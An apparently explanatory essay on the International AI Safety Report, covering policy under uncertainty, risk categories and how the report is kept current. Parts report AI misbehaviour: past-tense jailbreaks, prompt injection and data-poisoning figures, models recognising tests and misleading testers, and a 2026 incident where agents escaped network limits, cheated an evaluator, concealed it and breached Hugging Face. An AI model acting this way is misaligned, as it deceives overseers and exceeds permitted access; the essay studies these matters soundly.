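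Testers also cannot think of everything that users will try. Researchers got past the safety training of some models by putting harmful requests into the past tense, asking how people used to do something instead of how to do it. The trick is simple in hindsight, but testers can try only a limited number of the almost endless possible prompts.

Tests both overstate and understate what AI systems can do. Benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a system is because they leave out the complications of real work. One AI agent, for example, wrote code that functioned but needed considerable human effort on formatting, documentation and quality before anyone could use it. For assessments of danger, the greater worry is that a test will miss a skill the model has. Officials therefore can't correct for these errors by discounting every result by a fixed amount.

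Users' own reports are not a reliable substitute for testing. Bengio cites a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding up their work on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Tools have improved since, but the programmers' mistake shows that surveys can mislead. The best evidence comes from carefully observing real use, which is possible only after release, so Collingridge's problem applies here too.

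### A worked example

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the Report. Suppose a government thinks a suspected risk is real with probability *p*. It can adopt protective measures now at a cost of *c*, or wait a few years until it knows whether the risk is real. If the risk is real, society suffers harm *h* during the wait, and the government then pays *c* for the measures. If it isn't, the government pays nothing. Adopting the measures now would prevent a share *e* of *h*.

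The expected cost of acting now is *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*h*, which is the price of the measures plus the harm that they fail to prevent. The expected cost of waiting is *p*(*h* + *c*). Acting now is cheaper when

*p* · *e* · *h* > (1 − *p*) · *c*

The left side is the harm the government can expect to prevent by acting early, and the right side is the money it can expect to waste on a false alarm. Rearranging the formula shows that acting now is the better choice when the probability is above *c* / (*c* + *e* · *h*). The table shows this threshold for measures that cost 1.

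| Share of harm prevented (*e*) | Harm of 5 | Harm of 20 | Harm of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1) | 17% | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Half (0.5) | 29% | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| A tenth (0.1) | 67% | 33% | 9.1% |

If the harm would be 20 times the cost of the measures and the measures work perfectly, the government should act on any risk with more than about a 4.8% chance of being real. If the measures prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to 33%. Two officials who agree that a risk has a 10% chance of being real could still reach opposite conclusions because one has more faith in the measures.

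Public arguments about AI tend to focus on *p*, but *e* matters just as much and is also poorly known. The International AI Safety Report finds only limited evidence on how well current risk management works in practice. Research on safeguards can therefore help people decide whether to act, even if it reveals nothing new about the danger.

The model leaves out a good deal, and two of the omissions make waiting look better than it is. It assumes that the government can still get full protection after the wait, which is wrong if the harm is irreversible or the dangerous AI model is already on thousands of private computers. It also ignores the possibility that late control may cost more than early control, as Collingridge warned.

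It also assumes that the government cannot recover the cost of a false alarm. If the government could recover half the cost by repealing the measures, the threshold in the example with weak measures would fall from 33% to 20%. If the measures became hard to repeal and kept costing money, the threshold would rise. A review date in a law can therefore be as useful as a better forecast, because it makes unnecessary measures easier to repeal.

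The most doubtful assumption is that waiting will show which risks are real. The only benefit of waiting is learning that some warnings were false. If companies keep their test results private and nobody has to report accidents, the government may know no more after waiting than it did before, and it will also have borne the harm that occurred in the meantime.

### Ways through

In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that early warning systems might ease the dilemma, as might the risk management frameworks that companies and governments were drawing up. Some frameworks trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, as many developers' if-then commitments do. Others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before it releases a model.

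A framework with triggers lets a developer prepare expensive safeguards without using them until they seem necessary, so a false alarm wastes less. It works best when a warning sign comes well before the harm. If a capability emerges suddenly, there may be no time between the warning and the harm, and if a test misses the capability because of the evaluation gap, the safeguards won't be triggered.

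Under a trigger, a developer can release a model unless someone finds a danger, so missing evidence doesn't prevent release. A requirement to show safety first keeps the model in the laboratory until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. Engineers in other fields call such an argument a *safety case*, which is a structured set of claims, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. AI developers can't yet offer the firm guarantees expected of safety cases in those fields. A regulator with a high standard might therefore block nearly every new model, while one with a low standard would approve models on the basis of well-written documents, without good evidence that the models are safe.

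The companies that added safeguards in 2025 did so because they could not rule out that their models could help novices develop biological weapons. They took a course between the two approaches, treating this uncertainty as a reason for caution but not as a reason to stop. This seems a sensible response to weak tests, although it depended on the companies' own judgement of what their results meant.

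Governments can also shorten the wait for evidence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio reports that China, the EU and the United States, among others, have called for and begun to introduce measures that produce more of it, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures are recent, and he is cautious about how useful they will be. Governments can also strengthen hospitals and power grids without knowing which emergency is coming, since this would help in many kinds.

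### The objection that evidence will not come by itself

Casper and colleagues object to the demand that AI rules meet a high standard of evidence, which they say leads governments to neglect whatever companies and researchers have not studied. They think it is a mistake to assume, as talk of a dilemma suggests, that evidence arrives with time and governments only have to decide how long to wait. They cite the Report as a source but do not address its dilemma directly.

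They argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Researchers study what they can measure, so they detect a model's openly racist statements more easily than its subtler associations. Disasters without precedent leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it exploded in 1986. The companies that regulation would affect also produce much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

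Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the campaigns that delayed action on tobacco and climate change. They print three quotations without names and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a doctor who testified to the US Congress about smoking in 1965, one from a climate sceptic in 1990, and one from a letter that members of Congress wrote about AI in 2024. The quotations are strikingly similar, but the comparison proves less than Casper and colleagues suggest, because people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right rather than stalling. By 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and there is nothing comparable for the most severe risks from AI.

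Their proposal is more convincing than their analogy. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to quickly adopt rules that make companies record and report what they know. Without such rules, a company may have good reason not to write down its concerns. Lawyers warn engineers that an email about a design fault could be shown to a jury, so some of the evidence a government is waiting for may never exist.

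They list 15 measures of this kind, among them a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. In February 2025 they gave the EU full credit for nine and the UK for only one, its safety institute. These scores are out of date, but they show how much governments could have done without settling any dispute about future risks.

The worked example partly supports this argument. A reporting rule that costs a tenth as much as a full safety regime and prevents a tenth of the harm has the same threshold of 4.8%, before counting the value of the information it produces. But Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" next to the large-scale risks of AI. They should compare it with the part of those risks that the paperwork would remove, which could be small. The evaluation gap also limits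 the benefit, because a reporting rule is less useful when the test results it makes companies publish are unreliable.

Some critics complain that reporting duties are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. Others fear that such duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. This answer is less convincing to a company that expects policymakers to respond to headlines rather than mainly to evidence.

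### The demand for better evidence

That paper mainly criticized a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wanted a high standard of evidence for any "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues complained that the article's recommendations were too vague to act on and that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to companies. Bommasani and his co-authors later added a general note about unlisted affiliations. An undisclosed interest is a fair reason to read an argument more carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

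Bommasani and a larger group returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in July 2025. The article, which co-author Ho (2025) also published on a Stanford website as *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argues that governments as different as the EU and the Trump administration need evidence to reach their goals. But the group now also argues that "policy should accelerate evidence generation", as quoted by Beckwith (2025) in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*. Their critics largely agree on this point. Bommasani and Stephen Casper both belong to the writing group of the 2026 edition, so the Report's own team includes both sides of the earlier dispute.

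The *Science* article still challenges the Report, because it argues that a summary of the evidence is not enough. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* calls the Report "the starting point" and urges policymakers to help scientists form a consensus, while admitting that divisions among AI researchers will make this hard. The Report's writers could reply that a consensus formed because officials wanted one would be less informative than an honest account of the disagreement. The *Science* article also observes that what counts as credible evidence differs across areas of AI policy, which makes a single high standard difficult to apply. For example, a regulator can count cases of fraud but has to rely on experiments and reasoning to assess a danger that has never occurred.

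### The case against acting early

Some writers think hasty regulation is the greater danger. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep the existing rules until they understand the *marginal* risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of older computer systems. In 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, he wrote that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues, who oppose this attitude, quote both men as examples of it.

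Casado's question about marginal risk is a good one, and the Report asks it too. It resembles the question of uplift. The Report may also understate the downside of early action because it leaves most of the benefits of AI out of its assessment. A rule that delays a useful medical tool does harm, which belongs in *c*.

Waiting until everyone understands the marginal risk is a problem because developers hold much of the relevant evidence. If a government must have the evidence before it can require disclosure, but can't get the evidence without disclosure, it will wait a long time. Casado's standard makes sense for bans and expensive restrictions, but it is much too high for a duty to report accidents.

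Slow government can be used to argue both for and against early regulation. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a technology policy blog, lists political dysfunction among the reasons law falls behind technology. Supporters of early regulation can conclude that a slow legislature ought to start soon. But a legislature that is slow to pass a law will probably be slow to repeal it, so an early mistake could last for years.

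Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2026 edition, make a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI are meaningless, because there is no past data to check them against, and that governments should not base policy on them. If they are right, nobody can fill in *p* in the worked example. But a government that declines to estimate *p* still has to choose, since doing nothing has the same effect as deciding that the risk is below the threshold. The objection is strongest against burdensome measures that make sense only if the probability is above, say, 10%, because no one can currently tell 5% from 15%. It is much weaker against measures that impose little burden and are easy to repeal, since these would be worth having at either figure.

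## How the report sorts risks and what it leaves out

In the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues examine eight risks in three categories. *Malicious use* covers harm that people deliberately cause with AI systems. *Malfunctions* occur when a system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way. *Systemic risks* result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy.

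The report sorts risks by how the harm comes about, not by its size. If a scammer clones a woman's voice and uses it to ask her father for money, that is malicious use. If a chatbot invents a court case and a lawyer cites it, that is a malfunction. If hundreds of publishers stop hiring junior writers because chatbots do the work well enough, the risk is systemic, because nobody meant any harm and every system worked.

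Four of the eight risks are malicious uses: criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The two malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The two systemic risks are effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own views and act on them.

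*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, divides AI risks in much the same way. It sorts them by who or what is mainly responsible: people who misuse AI, AI systems that pursue goals other than the ones people intended, or interactions that no single actor planned. This helps show where someone could intervene. But the survey cites an analysis of more than 1,600 documented risks, many of which didn't fit cleanly into one category. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that their categories overlap and do not cover everything.

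### A case that fits two categories

AI companions are chatbots designed to engage people emotionally, often in the role of a friend or partner. Suppose a company tunes its companion app to keep people talking, and some users become dependent on it. Bengio and colleagues discuss this under malicious use, in the section on manipulation, although they describe the effect as unintended. They discuss it again under systemic risks, in the section on human autonomy.

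The section on manipulation is mostly about what the chatbot writes. Its possible remedies include training models to avoid manipulative replies, monitoring their output and labelling it as AI-generated. The section on autonomy focuses on what happens to the user over months or years, with much of its discussion on loneliness, weakened skills and the lack of long-term studies. Neither section has much on the company's decision to tune the app for engagement. The most relevant idea in either is to train models to promote users' wellbeing, which may conflict with what users want in the moment.

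The section on autonomy also gives a more favourable view of teaching people to use AI well than the section on manipulation does. Under manipulation, Bengio and colleagues find little evidence that such teaching helps, and report that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived as others. Under autonomy, they list it among the proposed remedies but add that its usefulness depends heavily on context. An education minister who read only the autonomy section might fund a course with more confidence than the evidence supports.

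The report also splits loss of control. The section under malfunctions covers the *active* kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In the *passive* kind, people rely on AI for so many important decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The discussion of autonomy partly covers similar scenarios.

### What changed between editions

The three categories have stayed the same since 2024, but the risks in them have changed. The table uses slightly shortened section titles from each edition.

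| Category | 2024 interim report | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Renamed |
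| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed |
| Malicious use | Dual use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Renamed |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | None | Dropped |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | None |
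| Systemic | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Renamed |
| Systemic | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | None | Dropped |
| Systemic | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | None | Dropped |
| Systemic | Environment | Environment | None | Dropped |
| Systemic | Privacy | Privacy | None | Dropped |
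| Systemic | Copyright | Copyright | None | Dropped |
| Systemic | None | None | Human autonomy | Added |

Some sections have new names because their subject has changed. In 2026, the section previously called "Manipulation of public opinion" covers both propaganda and chatbots that flatter a lonely user. Bengio and colleagues explain that research has shifted from misleading content broadcast at scale towards subtler effects such as flattery and emotional exploitation.

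The autonomy section is new because the problem grew quickly. Some companion apps now have tens of millions of users. OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly a million people if 700 million use it each week. At the India summit in February 2026, Bengio gave psychological effects as an example of something "we could not even imagine a year ago", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026).

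In a footnote on the narrower scope, Bengio and colleagues name bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues that the 2025 edition also addressed. They don't mention the other two topics whose sections they dropped, the global divide in AI research and market concentration. The section on jobs still covers inequality between countries, and the chapter on risk management covers reliance on a few models. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in his foreword that the edition reviews "concentration of power", but it has no section on that topic.

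The new edition also still briefly mentions the four named topics. Its table of reliability failures includes biased medical information and an AI agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that the new edition only touches on bias, which the previous one had covered in detail. The same article lists the environment among the threats the new edition covers, so even a careful reader can miss what was removed. A regulator who wants a full section on biased AI systems still has to use the 2025 edition, whose evidence stops in December 2024.

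### The reasons for a narrower scope

Bengio writes in his foreword that the team narrowed the scope after "extensive consultation", though he does not name the people consulted. One reason he gives is that a rigorous review is especially valuable at the frontier of AI capabilities, where uncertainty is high. The second is that other bodies, including the UN Panel, already assess or plan to assess the broader effects of AI.

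The first reason is sensible because expert time is scarce. If many lawyers and economists already study copyright, another summary adds less than a careful account of a danger that only a few laboratories can test for. The second reason was weaker when the edition came out, because the UN Panel didn't publish even a preliminary report until five months later. Until then, governments had a plan for a broader assessment but no current replacement for the dropped sections.

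The definition of emerging risks also does not explain the selection very well. Bengio and colleagues define them as risks that arise at the frontier of capabilities. Yet they report that many tools for making harmful fake content are free or low-cost and require no technical expertise, which makes them a poor example of the frontier. AI's environmental impact is a better example, since they estimate that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, enough for millions of American homes. But the edition treats this demand as a possible limit on AI's growth and has no section on the damage it might do.

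### Does it favour speculative harms?

Many critics of AI policy complain that dramatic future dangers draw attention away from present harms. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, objects to the "outsized attention" given to superintelligence while highly capable models already need governing. The group says it takes long-term risks seriously but rejects them as the sole focus. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, criticizes AI companies more harshly. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her accusing them of distracting from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

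Neither of them was writing about the Report, and there appears to be no published critique of the decision to narrow it in 2026. Their complaint applies to it only in part. The 2026 edition covers eight risks, and loss of control is the only one that its writers thought the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to pose. The section on criminal content reports a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made intimate images of them without consent. The same section also describes fraudsters who used cloned voices or fake video to get executives to transfer millions. The section on jobs cites a study of one online platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release.

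Which harms count as speculative rather than present also changes over time. Bengio told Transformer at the launch that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", referring partly to early signs of deception in frontier models. If the Report had left such risks out in 2025 as too speculative, its readers would have been less prepared a year later.

The critics have a point about what the writers removed. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk about the Report, Bengio gave bias, fake content and privacy violations as examples of short-term, well-established risks, and placed loss of control and help for terrorists further in the future. Two of the three well-established risks no longer have a section. This follows from choosing risks by how uncertain they are, since a harm that researchers understand well is less likely to qualify, however many people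 it affects.

Most of the dropped topics also involve harm that can come from ordinary, legal business. A bank may use a biased model to screen loan applicants, a developer may train on a novelist's books, or a data centre may strain a town's power supply. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety, argues that discussions of risk often overlook inappropriate uses of AI and the actions of well-intentioned developers. The 2026 edition is more open to that criticism than to the charge of speculation, although its sections on jobs, reliability and autonomy partly address it.

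Politicians may have the opposite bias. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025), an article from an American think tank, observes that policymakers tend to dismiss threats to humanity's survival as overblown, and that the Paris summit of February 2025 moved away from them. A review that covers loss of control may therefore be correcting this neglect rather than overemphasizing the risk. Dropping six sections was still a serious loss, and a short chapter updating the evidence on those topics would have served governments better than a footnote.

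### An objection to the categories themselves

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, responded to the 2025 edition in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Dobbe (2025) complained that the Report's writers listed risks without discussing how complete the lists were or how the risks had been chosen. The 2026 edition, which he informally reviewed, does better on both counts. It warns that its survey is not exhaustive and gives reasons for its scope, but it still doesn't explain why these eight risks passed the test and others failed.

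Dobbe also objects to calling the harm from foreseeable malfunctions "unintended". The failures listed in the 2026 edition include a chatbot that told a passenger about a bereavement fare that did not exist. No one intended the error, but developers know that chatbots make things up, and a company that lets one answer questions about fares has accepted that some answers will be wrong. A regulator that records the case as a malfunction may ask for a more accurate model without asking why the company used a chatbot for that job.

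His argument comes from *system safety*, an engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of machines, people and organisations working together. On this view, a model is never safe or unsafe by itself. The criticism is fair, but a regulator can still use the three categories to sort reports of harm, as long as it then investigates who made the decisions in each case.

### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

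The Report uses "systemic risk" for harm that comes from widespread deployment, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bengio and colleagues point out the difference in a footnote.

When publishers stop hiring junior writers, the harm is systemic in the Report's sense because it results from many organisations adopting AI. It would hardly count as systemic in the AI Act's sense, because it is gradual, spread over many products, and hard to trace to the advanced capabilities of any one model.

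Suppose a terrorist uses a single very capable model to develop a biological weapon. The Report classifies this as malicious use, because one person intended the harm and widespread deployment played no part. Under the AI Act's definition it is clearly a systemic risk, and the Code of Practice includes such weapons on its list of systemic risks.

The confusion could mislead a compliance officer at an AI company who turns to the Report's chapter on systemic risks to prepare for the AI Act. That chapter covers jobs and autonomy. The material on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which matters more for the Act, is in the other two categories.

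Even people close to the Report use "systemic risk" loosely. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the 2026 edition, called for more attention to systemic risk at the India summit. Digital Watch's summary of her remarks lists manipulation, lost autonomy, anxiety about jobs and weaker social cohesion among her examples, but the 2026 edition classifies manipulation as a malicious use. Before quoting a statement about "systemic risk", it helps to check which sense the speaker meant.

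### From a list of risks to a threat model

A company that is about to release a model can use the Report's categories as a checklist. If the model can imitate voices, the section on criminal content would remind the company to consider fraud, blackmail, defamation and bullying, and the section on manipulation might prompt it to think about users who grow attached to the voice. All 14 rows of the table above make a better checklist than the eight risks in the 2026 edition, because a voice model can also work badly for some accents or reveal private information.

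A company that uses the report's risk categories as a checklist still needs a threat model. Under "fraud", for example, it has to work out which criminals might use its model, what else they would need (a recording of the voice, a relative's phone number, a bank account to receive the money), and whether a convincing voice is the part they lack.

Some sections of the 2026 edition break a risk into stages or conditions. The section on cyberattacks follows an attack from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. The one on weapons has a diagram of the stages of developing a biological weapon, marked to show where general-purpose AI or specialised biological tools could help. For loss of control to occur, Bengio and colleagues say an AI system needs sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. But they count the lack of detailed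 threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence on that risk.

The categories also don't show how likely each risk is. Bengio and colleagues warn that including a risk does not necessarily mean that it is likely, severe or requires action. The order of the sections isn't a ranking either. A company with money for only two safeguards would need another basis for choosing them. Computer Weekly reports that the edition lists prioritising such different risks among the open challenges.

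A single incident can also involve all three categories. For example, an attacker might hide instructions on a website. A hospital's AI agent reads the page, obeys the instructions and changes patients' appointments. The attack spreads because hundreds of other hospitals use the same agent. It began with malice, worked because of a malfunction and became serious because so many hospitals relied on one product. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes similar cascades, in which pressures across a whole system amplify individual failures. A security team has to trace the entire path to find the easiest place to stop the attack, which here might be requiring staff approval before the agent changes an appointment.

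## How the report is kept up to date

The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so an official who cites it in October 2026 relies on evidence at least ten months old. If the next edition comes out in February 2027, that evidence will be at least fourteen months old by then. Some of the research is older still, because studies take time to run and publish. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study for their estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

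One edition of the International AI Safety Report acknowledges that existing reviews of AI capabilities, including the report itself, are "static snapshots". A last-minute note by the Chair in 2025 and two key updates later that year were attempts to keep the report current.

### The Chair's note of 2025

The first full edition was completed on 5 December 2024, too early to cover the test results for OpenAI's o3, so Bengio discussed them in his added note. o3 beat many human experts on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio thought the results showed the promise of *inference scaling*, giving a model more computing power to work on each problem. This usually makes a model more expensive to use, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that researchers were bringing the price down. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate.

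In the note, Bengio wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew how o3 performed on open-ended tasks, and that there was no information to confirm or rule out major new dangers. He reminded readers that AI had become more capable since the writers finished their risk assessments. He listed cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control and energy use as areas that the results might affect, but he did not revise the sections on them. Readers could therefore tell that the section on cyberattacks, for example, was probably out of date, but not by how much.

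Because one person can write a note like this, it is quick to produce but carries less weight than a finding that the panel has commented on. The 2026 edition has no such note, although two months passed between its evidence cut-off and its publication.

### The first key update

By October 2025, Bengio and his lead writers thought a yearly report was too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) pointed out that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, had been new in January, and millions of people now used them every day. They worried that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving.

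The main finding of *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) was that new training techniques had produced large gains without much larger models. It reported that the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts in over 100 fields, up from fewer than 5% for models from early 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the best score rose from about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%.

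They also gave reasons to be wary of these scores. One analysis of SWE-bench Verified found that up to 35% of models' text matched the benchmark word for word, which suggests the models had memorised problems during training. On more realistic work, the best agents completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software company and fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service.

The second half of the update covered how these gains affected several risks. In one study, models were better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts tested. The time available to fix a software flaw after its disclosure had shrunk to days in some cases. A few studies had found that models could recognise a test and mislead the people running it, though mostly in laboratory conditions.

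### The second key update

The second update, published in November 2025, covered how well developers and governments were managing these risks. Bengio noted that this question had become more pressing because three leading developers were now relying on stronger safeguards as a precaution against biological misuse.

Bengio and his colleagues reported that *prompt injection*, in which an attacker writes an input designed to get around a model's safeguards, had become slightly less successful over time. But an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time, according to the developers' own figures. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a safeguard that blocks about 93% of attempts would still fail against half of the attackers who try ten times.

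Other results suggested that attacks were becoming easy compared with defence. As few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could make it misbehave in response to particular prompts. Researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but others could reverse some of these changes by training the models on fewer than 100 examples. Open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

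The update describes *defence-in-depth*, which means layering safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. If three independent safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, only one in a thousand would get past all three. Real safeguards are not fully independent, though, and the update cites research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack for each.

They also said it was too early to tell whether new rules and standards worked, since most dated from 2025. These included the EU's Code of Practice and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their risk management found that few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice.

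### A lighter review

The key updates went through a lighter review than the full editions. Both had the expert panel and the senior advisers, but the first update lists only five other people who commented, and the second lists three. Neither lists any companies or civil society organisations as reviewers, whereas the 2026 edition lists 48.

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations as contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. All four are on the 2026 edition's list of reviewers, so the department may have copied the names from there. Alternatively, the organisations may have commented on the updates without being credited.

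A lighter review lets the writers publish sooner and gives companies fewer chances to soften the text. It also makes mistakes more likely. The first update contains at least one garbled sentence, about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. A more serious risk is publishing a factual error that a specialist at a company or charity might have caught.

### What the 2026 edition changed

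The 2026 edition repeats much of what was in the updates, but the wording of some findings is different.

| Subject | Key updates, late 2025 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks that agents can complete | Over two hours of human work, with 50% success | About half an hour of human work, with 80% success |
| Software flaws found in a competition | 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities | 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software" |
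| Models that can recognise a test | A small number of studies, mostly in laboratories | "More common", and a reason that safety tests are harder to run |
| Jobs | Little overall effect, with a possible decline for young workers | No effect on overall employment, with some signs of lower demand for early-career workers |
| Society's ability to withstand harm | Left to the full edition | A section of its own |

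Dropping the word "synthetic" made the 77% figure less clear. Synthetic vulnerabilities are flaws created for a test, so the organisers know how many there are. Without that word, a reader could think the agent had found 77% of programmers' accidental mistakes. Nobody could calculate that percentage, because nobody knows how many accidental mistakes a large program contains. The first update also reported that the system had repaired 61% of the flaws, which is useful for judging whether such tools help defenders.

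The coding figures in the table are consistent because agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but they caused confusion at the launch. On the day Bengio and colleagues published the half-hour figure, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that agents could complete some tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The press release gave no success rate, so a journalist could not have known why the two figures differed so much.

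### First test: half an hour of coding

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that agents could "reliably" complete some coding tasks that would take a person about half an hour, compared with under 10 minutes a year earlier. The half-hour figure is the *80% time horizon* from a study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set and has agents attempt the same tasks. The 80% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time. The agent may take much more or less time.

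The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June that the best value was 3 hours and 6 minutes by May 2026, three months after the Report was published. That is about six times the Report's figure. There appears to be no reliable newer value.

Bengio and colleagues warned that the figure was rising and reported that it had doubled roughly every seven months. In July, the UN Panel put the doubling time for the complexity of AI tasks at four to seven months. The table below shows what an official would calculate by applying each rate to a starting figure of 30 minutes at the beginning of December 2025.

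| Time since the evidence cut-off | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (publication) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 6 months (end of May 2026) | 54 minutes | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 14 months (a year after publication) | 2 hours | 5 hours 39 minutes |

Even the faster rate gives less than half the value for May. Some of the difference may come from changes in measurement. METR introduced a new version of its time horizons in January 2026, and a correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%. The half-hour and May figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but a correction of that size cannot account for a sixfold increase.

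The original statement was a fair summary of the evidence at the time. In the same edition, Bengio and colleagues projected that agents could complete tasks of several hours by 2027 if the trend continued, but agents seem to have reached that level in the first half of 2026. A government that had planned training for programmers around this projection would have been about a year late.

METR's measure also has limits. A time horizon of three hours doesn't mean that an agent can replace a programmer for that long, because METR's tasks are well specified and leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and the need to coordinate with others. Many employers would also find one failure in five unacceptable.

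### Second test: loss of control

In the same edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems "lack the capabilities" to pose a risk of loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Five months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, examines the incident. Between May and July, agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that were supposed to be separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps.

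The incident does not meet the Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The agents took unauthorised actions, and for a while nobody stopped them, but people then regained control. The incident therefore doesn't contradict the Report's claim that the systems of late 2025 were not yet capable of causing such a loss of control.

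The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The definition does not require that control be hard to regain. One could argue that OpenAI was in this situation for part of the summer, since its restrictions had failed to constrain the agents. The panel does not make that claim. It treats the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control and does not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen.

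It is harder to say what the incident means for the word "capabilities". The agents showed that they could get out of a restricted environment, work together and conceal what they were doing, all of which would help a system escape human control, but not that they could keep going once people were determined to stop them. The February sentence may still be literally true, but it is now much less reassuring.

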